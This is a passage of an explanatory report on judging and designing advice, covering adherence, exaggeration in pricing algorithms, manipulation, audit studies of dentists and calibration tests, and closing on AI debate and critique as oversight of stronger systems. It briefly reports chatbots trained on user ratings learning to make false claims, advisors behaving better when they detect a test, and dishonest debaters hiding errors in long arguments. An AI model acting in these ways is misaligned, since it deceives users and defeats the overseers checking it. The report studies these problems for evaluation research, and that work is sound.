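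In Liang and colleagues' study with human shoppers, people who gave the chatbot trained with hindsight higher ratings before learning the outcome also tended to have higher utility. There was no significant relationship for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. This fits Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. The results suggest that a rating is more informative about an advisor that has not learned to raise it by means other than giving better advice, so a developer could keep some kinds of user feedback out of training and use them only to check the advisor.

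The shoppers' second ratings were also a form of approval, and in them the honest chatbot scored more than a full point higher than the misleading one. Asking users again once the consequences are visible would therefore remove much of the problem, though it would help less with credence goods. The Claude users who had come to believe something false, and had sometimes already acted on it, still tended to give a thumbs-up.

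## When should an advisor consider whether its advice will be followed?

An advisor who cares only about outcomes still has a reason to predict whether people will follow its advice, because even good advice doesn't help if nobody follows it. Suppose a physiotherapist can recommend either of two exercise programmes for a painful knee, and patients who follow neither have a 40 per cent chance of recovering.

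| | Demanding programme | Easier programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who follow it | 30% | 70% |
| Recovery rate of those who follow it | 80% | 60% |
| Recovery rate of those who don't | 40% | 40% |
| Recovery rate of all patients | 52% | 54% |

The last row comes from

$$\text{recovery rate} = \text{rate without the programme} + \text{adherence} \times \text{gain from following it}$$

so the demanding programme adds 0.30 × 40 = 12 percentage points and the easier one adds 0.70 × 20 = 14. (The gains have to be real effects of the exercises. If followers would have recovered more often anyway, like the men who took their placebo faithfully, the calculation fails.)

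If reminders raised adherence to the demanding programme from 30 to 40 per cent, the programme would add 16 points to the recovery rate and become the better recommendation, although patients would still follow the easier one far more often. The ranking changes at 35 per cent adherence. A physiotherapist who looked only at adherence would choose the easier programme above or below that rate, and one who ignored adherence would always choose the demanding one. Adherence matters here because it multiplies the gain from following a programme. If a programme did nothing, the recovery rate would stay at 40 per cent even if every patient followed it.

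The averages also don't show which patients do better and which do worse. Suppose the 30 patients in every 100 who would follow the demanding programme would also follow the easier one. If everyone gets the easier one, 6 fewer of these 30 recover, but 8 more recover among the 40 who would follow only the easier one. A physiotherapist who could tell the two groups apart would do better than one who recommended the same programme to everyone, since 60 patients in 100 would recover (24 + 24 + 12).

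Some medical researchers try to make this distinction. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), which concerns hepatitis C treatment for people who also have HIV, shows how to choose a treatment using the adherence predicted under each option. In *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025), the provider chooses how burdensome the treatment will be. Adherence can also change over time. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues model patients whose capacity to engage with treatment depends on both what the app has recommended and what they have already done. In such a model, a demanding recommendation today can affect whether the patient follows the next one.

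### What people say they would rather be shown

*Good for the Many or Best for the Few?* (Dove, Balestra and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes goal-directed advice, which gives the people who follow it a better chance of reaching their goal, from adoption-directed advice, which more people follow. The researchers asked online workers in the United States which kind an app should show. Each participant considered either driving to an airport, investing for retirement, training for a 5-kilometre race or living more healthily. Some answered as the app's developer and some as its user, while others said which advice was more ethical.

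Of the 817 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, 80.5 per cent preferred goal-directed advice. The share ranged from 78 to 83 per cent across the three roles and from 74 to 90 per cent across the four situations.

This result does not show that people would accept fewer successes overall for the sake of committed users, because someone who cared only about the total would also have chosen goal-directed advice, which did slightly better overall. In one version, the goal-directed advice worked for 90 per cent of those who followed it, and 15 per cent of users would follow it. The adoption-directed advice worked for 15 per cent of those who followed it, and 90 per cent would follow it. The other version replaced 90 and 15 per cent with 60 and 45 per cent. Users who followed neither kind of advice had a 1 per cent chance of success. The overall success rates were therefore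 14.4 per cent for goal-directed and 13.6 per cent for adoption-directed advice in the first version, and 27.6 and 27.4 per cent in the second.

Adoption-directed advice could be the better choice when partial success has value. People on an undemanding diet may benefit even if they miss their target, and many participants who preferred adoption-directed advice gave this kind of reason. None gave it for the airport, where nearly catching a flight is worth nothing, and the preference for goal-directed advice was strongest there. Participants who preferred goal-directed advice argued that an app can control the quality of its advice but not who follows it. Some who played the developer thought mainly of the business. They favoured adoption-directed advice because it would attract many users, or goal-directed advice because it would earn good reviews.

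### Advice that people follow only some of the time

The knee patients make one choice. Many decisions come in sequence, and a doctor may follow an algorithm's recommendation at one visit and her own habit at the next. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model this with a single number, θ, the probability that she follows the recommendation at any step:

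$$\text{what she does} = \theta \times \text{recommended policy} + (1-\theta) \times \text{usual policy}$$

A policy here lists what to do in every situation. The designer looks for the policy that produces the best mixture, rather than the one that would work best if she always followed it.

If each decision stands alone and θ is the same for every recommendation, the advisor should still recommend the best decision. The knee programmes don't meet the second condition, because patients follow one more readily than the other. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their model to such cases. When decisions depend on each other, partial adherence can make good advice harmful even if θ is constant.

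In a version of their example, a doctor's usual treatment is worth 0.50 to the patient. A new treatment is worth 0.55 if the doctor also handles the second step in a new way. If she starts the new treatment but handles the second step in her usual way, the result is worth −0.45. The table shows the average result of recommending the new treatment.

| How often the doctor follows each recommendation | Average value to the patient |
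| --- | --- |
| Never | 0.50 |
| 50% of the time | 0.28 |
| 90% of the time | 0.46 |
| 95% of the time | 0.50 |
| Always | 0.55 |

A doctor who follows nine in ten of the recommendations does worse than one who ignores them all. If she follows fewer than 95 per cent, the algorithm should recommend the old treatment. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence level θ between 0 and 1, there are problems in which ignoring partial adherence causes an arbitrarily large loss. Advice designed for partial adherence never does worse than the doctor's usual policy, because the designer can always recommend what she already does. She would then appear to follow all the advice, although the reliance level would exclude these cases. If the designer knows only that θ lies within some range, planning for the lowest value gives the best guaranteed result.

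They also simulated two standard problems and compared advice designed for full adherence with advice designed for the actual θ. In the first, a manager decides when to repair a machine. Advice designed for full adherence lost up to 13.34 per cent of the achievable value if his habit was never to repair the machine, and up to 4.01 per cent if his habit was to repair it once it broke. In the second, a doctor chooses among three doses of a drug. The largest loss was 6.52 per cent if she habitually gave the low dose, 0.97 per cent for the medium dose and almost nothing for the high one. These problems are stylised, so the percentages are a poor guide to real clinics, but the results suggest that a designer needs to know what users do when they ignore the advice as well as how often they ignore it.

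Their review of earlier work includes a case from the warehouses of the online retailer Alibaba, where Sun and colleagues changed the recommended box size for orders on which workers seemed likely to overrule the algorithm. Workers then deviated 19.3 per cent less often, and packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. Some of the earlier deviations had been sensible, because the algorithm did not know which items workers could fold or squash into a smaller box.

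### Exaggerating to get a response

An advisor may be tempted to overstate advice when people follow it only part of the way. The homeowner who thought her house was worth £300,000 moved three quarters of the way towards the estate agent's figure. If the agent believes the true value is £360,000 and wants her to reach it, he should say £380,000. Liu and Sinchaisri point out that the advisor may also have to allow for a second source the user consults.

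Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, found signs of exaggeration in room prices at nine hotels. A company's algorithm recommended prices and the hotel managers set them. The company charged a fixed fee, but it advertised how much its customers' revenue had grown, so both sides wanted good prices. The algorithm could update a recommendation with almost no effort, while a manager had to log in and think about each price change. Recommendations changed about once a week, while the prices of the same rooms changed about once every 35 days.

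Managers were more likely to act on large changes in the recommended price. On a given day, they updated fewer than 1 per cent of prices if the recommendation had not changed since the last update, but more than 11 per cent if it had changed by more than 10 per cent. The company could therefore prompt managers to act sooner by exaggerating the changes it recommended.

When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly about 85 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent after a large change. When they set a price by hand, it moved by only 0.72 per cent for every 1 per cent change in the recommendation. Garcia and colleagues estimate that recommendations exaggerated price changes by 20 per cent on average, ranging from 5 to 50 per cent between hotels. The 0.72 figure alone would imply 39 per cent, but that is too high because managers take the trouble to set their own price mainly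 when they disagree with the algorithm. The researchers did not have access to the algorithm, so their estimate depends on a model that assumes the company chooses the exaggeration in its own interest.

According to the model, the managers' decisions reduced the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1 to 2 per cent compared with never changing a price. Letting the algorithm set prices directly would have reduced it by 4 to 36 per cent. Most of that gain came from changing prices more often, and only about a tenth came from removing exaggeration. Making advice easier to follow may therefore help more than making it more forceful. Some pricing companies let the algorithm change prices within an agreed range and require approval only for changes outside it.

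A company that judged its algorithm by how often managers copied its recommendations would have missed this, because managers copied them most closely after it recommended the largest changes. Training an algorithm to maximise adherence could unintentionally teach it to exaggerate, much as training on ratings taught chatbots to make false claims.

### Fear of departing from a recommendation

A recommendation can also change how bad a mistake is for the user. A judge who releases a defendant who then commits a crime may face more blame if an algorithm advised against release than if it recommended release. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives two possible reasons. Institutions may investigate departures from a recommendation, and people may treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly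 than gains.

Suppose that jailing someone who would have caused no trouble does harm worth 1, and releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime does harm worth 4. The judge should release defendants whose risk, given everything he knows, is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+4} = 20\%$$

If the algorithm recommends jail and he fears an extra personal penalty of 5 for a mistaken release, his threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5) = 10 per cent. He now jails defendants with a risk between 10 and 20 per cent, even though his risk estimate already includes the algorithm's information and releasing them would do less expected harm.

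McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as this fear grows, adherence rises or stays the same, while decisions get worse or stay the same. In some settings, giving any recommendation is worse than giving none, because the judge stops using what he learned in the courtroom. They propose giving the feared recommendation less often than the algorithm's best decision would suggest. They also propose a neutral "don't know" when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain, or withholding its risk score in borderline cases. Withholding advice loses some information but leaves the judge free to use his own. The argument is theoretical, and its strength depends on how large the fear is and how much information the user has that the algorithm lacks.

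### Learning from people who disagree

Withholding a recommendation can also improve later advice. Komiyama and Noda, in *Deviation-Based Learning*, consider a navigation app that has traffic data, which local drivers lack, but doesn't have their knowledge of which roads are dangerous. The app records whether a driver took the recommended route, but not how the trip went. If a local driver avoids an empty road that the app recommends, the app can infer that something is wrong with the road.

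This works while the app is poor. Once the app is fairly good, drivers follow it even when they have doubts, because its knowledge of the traffic usually outweighs its remaining errors about the roads. Their choices then no longer reveal what they know, so the app stops learning while it still makes mistakes.

Besides recommending one of the two routes, Komiyama and Noda's app can tell drivers that it is "on the fence" because both seem about equally good. A driver who gets this message uses her own knowledge, and her choice shows whether the app has overrated or underrated the road. Each choice roughly halves the app's uncertainty, and the driver loses little because the routes are close in value. In simulations, the total loss to drivers from taking the worse route was 11.82 when the app always named a route and 0.127 when it could say it was on the fence. The loss was 3.23 with a third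 version, which used early drivers to gather information before it tried to help anyone. Komiyama and Noda note that drivers might abandon an app that did this if they felt it was taking advantage of them.

They warn against using the rate at which users follow recommendations as a key performance indicator, because a high rate may mean that users have stopped contributing what they know. Their solution requires users with expert knowledge, and the app must be able to identify them, because a tourist's choice between two unfamiliar roads would give the app no useful information.

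An advisor may also stay silent because the advice is not worth the interruption. The system in *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) can prompt workers to seek shade or drink water, but it sends nothing when the measured drop in a worker's health is small.

### Where fitting advice becomes manipulation

A physiotherapist who recommends the easier programme because her patient is likely to keep it up is adapting her advice to him. If she falsely claims that it works for 80 per cent of those who follow it, she is lying. People disagree about cases in between, such as recommending the easier programme without mentioning the harder one.

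There is a reasonable case for not mentioning a daunting exercise programme to a patient with a bad knee. No consultation has room for every option, so every advisor has to select, and no order of presenting the options is neutral. The patient came for a better knee, and full information has not helped him if the programme puts him off exercise altogether. He may even have asked for something he can stick to. Some of Dove and colleagues' participants defended giving advice that people are likely to follow as the more realistic plan.

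However, the physiotherapist is judging him by how other patients behave. If he is one of the 30 in 100 who would have followed the demanding programme, she lowers his chance of recovery from 80 to 60 per cent by not mentioning it, and he will probably never find out. Skill at predicting what people will accept also serves any goal an advisor has, so a clinic could use the same predictions to sell its most profitable programme.

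One defence of exaggeration is that it does not deceive users who expect it. In Garcia and colleagues' model, managers know how much the algorithm exaggerates on average and allow for it. They still copy many of the exaggerated prices, because one click is easier than working out a better price. The company cannot easily stop exaggerating, because managers who expected exaggeration would discount an honest recommendation too. But users without the managers' experience would take the exaggeration at face value.

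One common test is whether the advisor could explain the method openly. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) adopts a version from the philosopher John Rawls, called the publicity principle. The explanation "I suggest this one because most people manage to keep it up" passes the test easily, but "I said £380,000 because I expected you to go only three quarters of the way" fails it.

The test is less decisive when the advisor chooses true statements for their effect. Dove and colleagues suggest that a health app could, with the user's consent, present a demanding plan as a challenge by pointing out how few people adopt it. This is acceptable if manipulation requires falsehood. But if manipulation includes working on someone's pride instead of informing her judgement, her consent matters a great deal, and she can hardly give detailed consent to a technique that might stop working once she understood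 it.

The physiotherapist may not have to choose between honesty and results. She could describe both programmes, say how many patients keep up each one, and recommend the easier one to anyone in doubt. If patients knew themselves perfectly, 60 in 100 would recover, as many as if she could predict their behaviour. Some will overestimate themselves, choose the demanding programme and give up. But suppose the 30 who can manage the demanding programme choose it, and hearing about it discourages nobody else. Then openness would do worse than recommending the easier programme to everyone only if more than 30 of the 40 who can manage just the easier one made this mistake.

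## How can advice be judged when outcomes are late, noisy or disputed?

The physiotherapist can choose well between her two exercise programmes only if someone has followed earlier patients and counted how many recovered. For many kinds of advice, such a count needs thousands of people or takes decades, and the people advised may disagree with the researcher about what counts as success.

### What outcomes cannot settle

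Suppose two debt advisors have similar clients. Because the first gives better advice, 65 per cent of the first advisor's clients are out of debt after a year, compared with 60 per cent of the second's. If we pick one client of each at random, there is a 26 per cent chance that only the first advisor's client is out of debt (0.65 × 0.40) and a 21 per cent chance that only the second's is (0.60 × 0.35). Otherwise, both are out of debt or both are still in debt. Single cases are therefore almost no evidence of which advisor is better.

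A researcher who compares two groups usually accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that isn't there (the significance level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of finding one that is (the power). If the success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

people, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For rates of 60 and 65 per cent, that is about 1,470 per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. If only half of the clients followed the better advice, and it helped only those who did, the success rate would rise by 2.5 points instead of 5, and the trial would need nearly 6,000 people per group.

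The operator of a popular chatbot can find 6,000 users within minutes, but it cannot easily find out what happened to them. It may also have to wait a long time for the outcome. Someone who takes pension advice at 30 learns at 70 how it turned out, long after the operator has replaced the model that gave it.

Even in a large, long trial, researchers have to define success. Suppose a widow asks whether to sell her house. A researcher might count the money she has ten years later, while she cares more about living near her friends. She may also want to make the decision herself. In that case, if an advisor talks her into the choice she would eventually have made alone, her finances and friendships are the same, but she has lost the chance to decide for herself. Asking people about their goals beforehand helps, though goals change, sometimes because of the advice.

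Evaluators therefore also use evidence that arrives sooner. One source is simulated outcomes, as in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, but these require a simulator that can determine how the advice would turn out.

### Undercover cases with a known answer

An evaluator who invents the case can know the right answer before the advisor responds. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent 180 dentists a test patient who needed no treatment, and 28 per cent recommended treatment.

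In the study that Gottschalk and colleagues describe in their 2017 working paper, the patient was a man in his twenties with slight decay that had not gone beyond the enamel of a tooth. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a tooth, and four reference dentists independently agreed that he needed no filling. The researchers drew 180 dentists at random from the canton of Zurich, and the patient took the same X-ray to each of them so that they all had the same evidence. The researchers sent more than 6,000 emails to find a suitable patient, trained him with a script, and had the reference dentists re-examine his teeth during the study to check that the decay had not advanced.

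In 180 visits, 50 dentists (28 per cent) recommended at least one filling. They proposed between one and six each, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, and together named at least 13 different teeth. The margin of error on the 28 per cent is about 6.5 percentage points either way, which is precise for so few visits. The researchers could mark each recommendation right or wrong, but a trial of outcomes needs far more people because advice is only one of many influences on how someone fares. A study of satisfied customers would probably have missed the wrong recommendations.

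An audit can also help separate error from self-interest, because the evaluator can change one feature of the case and leave the rest alone. The test patient posed as a banker in an expensive suit on some visits and as a student in cheap clothes on others. When he gave no hint that he was seeking another opinion, 17 of 45 dentists recommended fillings to the student and 9 of 45 to the banker. Misreading the X-ray alone should not produce such a gap. But the gap disappeared among dentists who heard that he had also uploaded his X-ray to an online advice site. With 45 visits per group, chance could account for some of this pattern.

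Dentists who recommended needless fillings could offer a first appointment after 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the other dentists. Gottschalk and colleagues think dentists with free appointments may be recommending unnecessary work to fill them. But the waits may also be shorter because patients avoid dentists who seem bad at their job, and the researchers cannot rule out that the needless recommendations were diagnostic errors.

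This method works only for cases with a clear answer. The researchers chose decay that was easy to diagnose, so the result does not show how the same dentists would handle a difficult tooth. They also could not test for undertreatment, because the patient would have had to go without treatment he needed throughout the study.

Financial advice has fewer right answers, since the best investment depends on the client's plans and tolerance for risk. But some advice is hard to defend for almost anyone, such as moving from a cheap, well-diversified portfolio to an expensive one. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors posing as clients to financial advisers. Some auditors held portfolios built by chasing recent high returns, which earns advisers money. Others held low-fee index funds, which earn advisers little, or a large amount of one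 company's stock. The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that earned them money. They recommended actively managed funds with higher fees even to clients who already held diversified, low-fee portfolios.

An evaluator can send a chatbot thousands of variations of test cases at almost no cost. But Bean and colleagues' Oxford study showed that a model can do well on a full medical scenario and still help ordinary people very little. The person presenting the case should therefore be someone who might leave out details or miss the correct suggestion. An advisor that detects a test may also behave better than usual, so the cases have to look real.

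### Expert review

When nobody can construct a case with a known answer, experts can read real advice and judge it. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) did this in *When AI Gives Advice*, using 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each request, raters compared the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing who wrote them. The 161 raters agreed or disagreed with six statements about each reply, such as that it was likely to be effective and that it suited the recipient's situation. They then ranked the four replies twice, first by overall effectiveness and then by how much good each would do if the person followed it for several months.

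The raters preferred both models to the best Reddit comments on all six statements and in both rankings. They rated GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on everything except avoiding flattery, although GPT-5 was newer and generally more capable. The preference for AI does not seem to come from mistaking its replies for human writing, since raters judged the models' replies to be AI-generated far more often than they did the Reddit comments.

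The ranking for long-term benefit is a forecast, because the experts had only the post to go on and nobody knew whether its author had followed any of the advice. The researchers recruited the experts online by stated occupation, such as teacher, personal trainer, therapist or recruitment consultant, and acknowledge that they may not technically be experts. Luettgau and colleagues' trial dealt with other topics and longer conversations, but it showed that people can readily follow GPT-4o's advice without a measurable lasting benefit.

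Small changes in the question also changed how raters ranked advice. In a second study by Kumar and colleagues, 49 raters compared four edited replies. They ranked Reddit comments revised by a language model first for overall effectiveness, but revised GPT-4o replies first for long-term benefit. Length may also have affected the rankings. The model's revisions lengthened the average Reddit comment from 113 words to 317. When the model revised the same comments under constraints based on raters' feedback, the results averaged 120 words and came last in both rankings. A rater may see a longer reply as more thorough, but a person who struggles with self-discipline may not finish it.

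Expert review is more convincing when experts work separately and reach the same conclusion, as the four reference dentists did. If they disagree, averaging their scores hides that the right answer is in dispute. Experts who agree can still be wrong, because people with the same training can share a mistake. Review is best at catching errors visible in the text, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning, but it is weaker when the quality of the advice depends on facts the user never mentioned. Kumar and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was safe.

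### Early indicators

A researcher who cannot wait for an outcome can measure something that usually precedes it, such as savings after one year instead of income in retirement. This works if the advice affects the early measure and the later outcome together, but it may not do so even when the two are closely related among people who received no advice.

An early indicator can improve while the outcome it is meant to predict gets worse. People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die if they have frequent irregular heartbeats, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested these drugs on patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already reduced. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. In results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took either drug had died, compared with 26 of 743 who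 took a placebo.

Similarly, an app might persuade people to save £200 a month, and some of them might then pay for groceries with a credit card. Their savings would rise as planned while their debts grew faster. Measuring debts as well would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to do it.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019) reduces this risk by combining several early measures. The method uses older data to estimate how they jointly predict the later outcome, then applies that prediction to a new trial. In data from a Californian job-training programme, a year and a half of employment records was enough to estimate the programme's average effect on employment over nine years. The method assumes that the programme affects the later outcome only through the early measures, and that these measures still predict the outcome as they did in the older data. Both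 assumptions are safer for another job-training programme than for a new kind of advisor, which may change behaviour in ways not seen in the older data.

Popularity with users is an especially poor early indicator of how they will fare. In Angelucci and colleagues' trial in Mexico, the women had mostly stopped opening the mental health app within months, but they kept the benefit.

### Second opinions

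The user can also compare advisors herself by getting a second opinion. This doesn't require a trial or a known correct answer, but it costs money, and she has to decide whom to believe if the advisors disagree.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculate when a second opinion would have been worthwhile at the prices they found. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients really need a filling and every dentist recognises this. Of the 700 who don't need one, 28 per cent, or 196, receive a recommendation for one anyway. A patient who has just heard that he needs a filling is therefore one of 496, and his chance of needing it is 60 per cent. If all 496 see another dentist, that dentist will tell 72 per cent of the 196, about 141, that they can go home. With a filling at 535 francs, the expected saving per patient is

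$$\frac{141}{496} \times 535 \approx 152 \text{ francs}$$

and a second examination costs about 93. Seeing another dentist is worth it as long as fewer than 47 per cent of all patients need a filling. If the extra visit also costs the patient 50 francs' worth of time and trouble, the limit falls to 32 per cent.

The calculation favours second opinions in two ways. It assumes that dentists never overlook real decay, so a patient can safely believe whichever dentist finds none. In practice, that dentist may be the more careless of the two. It also assumes that the second dentist's mistakes are independent of the first's. That is plausible for the test patient, because the 28 per cent came from different dentists examining the same mouth, but another patient might have a shadow on his X-ray that almost every dentist would mistake for decay. Two chatbots trained on much the same text may also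 share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between advisors with different training.

Disagreement between advisors is more informative to an evaluator than agreement, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. Two dentists chosen at random would have disagreed about the test patient 40 per cent of the time. Another 8 per cent of the time, both would have recommended a needless filling, and an evaluator who looked only for disagreement would have missed those cases.

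The prospect of a second opinion might also make advisors more careful. In the dentist study, mentioning the online advice site did not significantly reduce needless recommendations overall. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that dentists may expect to justify their recommendation whatever advice the patient gets online. They also cite a laboratory experiment in which the option of a second opinion did significantly reduce overtreatment.

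### Regulators that monitor outcomes

A regulator can require firms to collect the evidence, since firms hold most of it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how banks, insurers and investment firms treat their customers, introduced its Consumer Duty in July 2023, requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The duty covers whether products suit customers, how price compares with value, whether customers understand what they buy, and the support they receive afterwards. Firms must monitor the results, look for groups of customers who fare worse than others, and have their boards review the evidence at least once a year.

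The duty differs from the liability rule in Erlei's markets, where the seller had to solve the customer's problem. A firm that sold a suitable fund at a fair price does not break the duty if share prices then fall. In the duty, "outcome" therefore partly means what this report would count as the quality of a decision. That is reasonable, because a firm that had to guarantee results would refuse to advise anyone on shares.

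Monitoring of this kind can reveal patterns that no single customer could see, such as insurers rejecting most claims from older people on one type of policy. But the firm benefits when the figures look good, and it chooses many of them. Its records also lack a comparison group, so no one can use them to separate the effect of the advice from differences between people who follow advice and people who don't. And a firm can improve its average outcome by turning away customers who are likely to fare badly, much as public report cards led some doctors to select their patients.

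### Advice given as a probability

An advisor who says "there is a 30 per cent chance of a clot" makes a claim that someone can check against many cases. The advisor is well calibrated if clots occur in about 30 per cent of the cases where he says 30 per cent, in about 10 per cent of those where he says 10, and so on.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose half of all patients with sore calves have a 10 per cent risk of a clot and half have a 50 per cent risk. An advisor who tells everyone "30 per cent" is perfectly calibrated, because 30 per cent of all patients have a clot, but his advice is useless for deciding who should have a scan. If a scan is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 20 per cent, following his advice would mean scanning every patient, when only the half with a 50 per cent risk should have one.

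The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, detects the difference. For each case, take the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, where 1 means that the event occurred and 0 that it didn't, and average over all cases. Lower scores are better. For the advisor who always says 30 per cent, the score is

$$0.3 \times (0.3 - 1)^2 + 0.7 \times (0.3 - 0)^2 = 0.21$$

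and for one who states the true risks it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 \times 0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.17$$

| Forecasts | Low-risk half | High-risk half | Calibrated? | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same for everyone | 30% | 30% | Yes | 0.21 |
| True risks | 10% | 50% | Yes | 0.17 |
| Always certain | 0% | 100% | No | 0.30 |

The last advisor distinguishes the two groups correctly but exaggerates, and scores worst of all. Exaggeration never improves the score on average. If the true risk is $p$ and the advisor says $f$, his expected score is $p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$, which is lowest when he says what he believes. No forecaster can avoid the first term. It is largest for risks near 50 per cent, so an advisor who takes only easy cases can score better than a more skilful one who takes hard cases. A fair comparison scores both on the same cases. In this example, about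 70 shared cases would separate the first two advisors by two standard errors. The debt example needed far more, 1,470 per group, because here the two advisors' forecasts differ by 20 percentage points on every case and both advisors see the same patients.

Scoring still requires someone to learn what happened, and advice, unlike a weather forecast, can change what happens. A doctor who hears that a patient's risk of a clot is 50 per cent may give a drug that prevents it, and the warning then looks wrong because the doctor acted on it.

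### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still pass a calibration test in the long run. She needs only the record of her past forecasts and a way to make random choices.

Suppose a forecaster must announce the chance of rain each day as a multiple of 10 per cent. If a figure has matched the weather so far, or she has never used it, she announces it. Otherwise every figure has been either too low or too high. A forecast of 0 per cent cannot have been too high and one of 100 per cent cannot have been too low, so there must be two neighbouring figures, say 40 and 50 per cent, where the lower has been too low and the upper too high. She chooses between them at random. Rain makes the record of 40 worse if she announced 40, and improves the record of 50 if she announced 50. Dry weather has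 the opposite effect. With suitable odds, the expected changes almost cancel whatever the weather does. Her total errors therefore grow much more slowly than the number of days, and in the long run each figure matches the frequency of rain on the days she announces it, apart from rounding.

Later work extended this result well beyond calibration. Silva (2020), in *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, describes its general conclusion as pessimistic. If a true expert can be confident of passing a test, a fake expert can pass it with the same probability.

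Silva replies that this conclusion comes largely from judging tests by their worst case. In his example, an expert states the chance of rain and passes if it rains after a forecast of 50 per cent or more, or stays dry after a lower one. A fake expert who picks a number at random passes half the time. On a day when the true chance of rain is exactly 50 per cent, a true expert also passes only half the time, so in the worst case the test is worthless. But if every chance of rain from 0 to 100 per cent is equally common, the true expert passes three quarters of the time on average. An observer who starts out thinking the expert equally likely to be true or fake should, after one failure, raise the probability that he is fake to two thirds. (The paper gives three quarters, but Bayes' rule gives 0.25/0.375.) Repeated tests would soon be decisive. This reply assumes that the observer has some idea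 of how often each chance of rain occurs, and such frequencies are easier to estimate for rain than for wars.

Another reply is to test forecasters against each other. The ignorant forecaster can match the frequency of rain, but someone who knows which days are risky will get a better Brier score. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that if at least one of two forecasters is informed, a simple comparison can reveal which one, unless the ignorant one makes nearly the same forecasts. This helps only if an informed rival exists, and it shows only how the forecasters compare with each other, as when the courier chooses between route apps.

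Silva then shows how a fake expert could pass even a well-designed test. Each client in his model has a piece of information that is worthless alone but useful when combined with the previous client's. A client who consults the expert tells her what he knows, and she combines it with what the previous client told her. In his simplest example, her advice is right three quarters of the time, and no number of predictions can distinguish her from a true expert who is right equally often. Silva suggests that the oracle of Delphi may have worked like this, because influential visitors kept its priests well informed.

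This is less of a problem for the user than it sounds, because the fake expert's advice is good and only her account of where it comes from is false. But if clients stopped coming, her advice would get worse, and they could not predict that from her past record.

### Weaker judges and stronger AI systems

If an AI system knows more than anyone available to check it, neither an undercover case nor an expert panel may be possible. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI Safety via Debate*, proposed having a second system look for the faults. A debate runs as follows:

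1. Two copies of a strong model receive a question and argue for different answers.
2. They take turns to make arguments and to point out errors in each other's.
3. A judge who knows less than either of them, usually a person or a weaker model, picks the winner.
4. If the developer uses debate for training, the winner receives the reward.

For example, a tenant asks whether an 80-page lease allows her to leave early. One model quotes a clause that seems to allow it. The other quotes a later clause that makes an exception for the first year. The judge has to understand two clauses instead of 80 pages. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for its weakest point. When outcomes are late, noisy or disputed, the method's main attraction is that the judge doesn't need to wait for them.

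Researchers test debate on questions whose answers they know, and hide some of the evidence from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without one. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. This made it a more favourable case than a question about whether to change jobs, for which no such text exists.

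Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a harder setting by asking people to judge claims about COVID-19, on which many already had strong views. Judges who heard two AI advisors argue opposite sides were about 10 per cent more accurate than judges who consulted only one. Those who began with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics did. A single persuasive chatbot can mislead people as easily as it informs them, and adding a second that contradicts it seems to offer some protection, at least when one of the two is defending the truth.

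In critique, a simpler method, one model writes an answer, another lists its faults, and a person decides which objections are valid. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Critique suits code because a reviewer can often confirm a bug once it is pointed out, whereas an objection to medical advice may be as hard to check as the advice itself.

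Debate has a related weakness. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long that the honest one knows it contains an error but cannot find it in time. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose that one model break its argument into smaller claims and the other assign each claim a probability instead of having to locate the error. They prove that an honest model can then win without much more computation than its opponent, provided the argument does not depend on tiny differences in those probabilities. This result is theoretical, and real arguments may not meet that condition.

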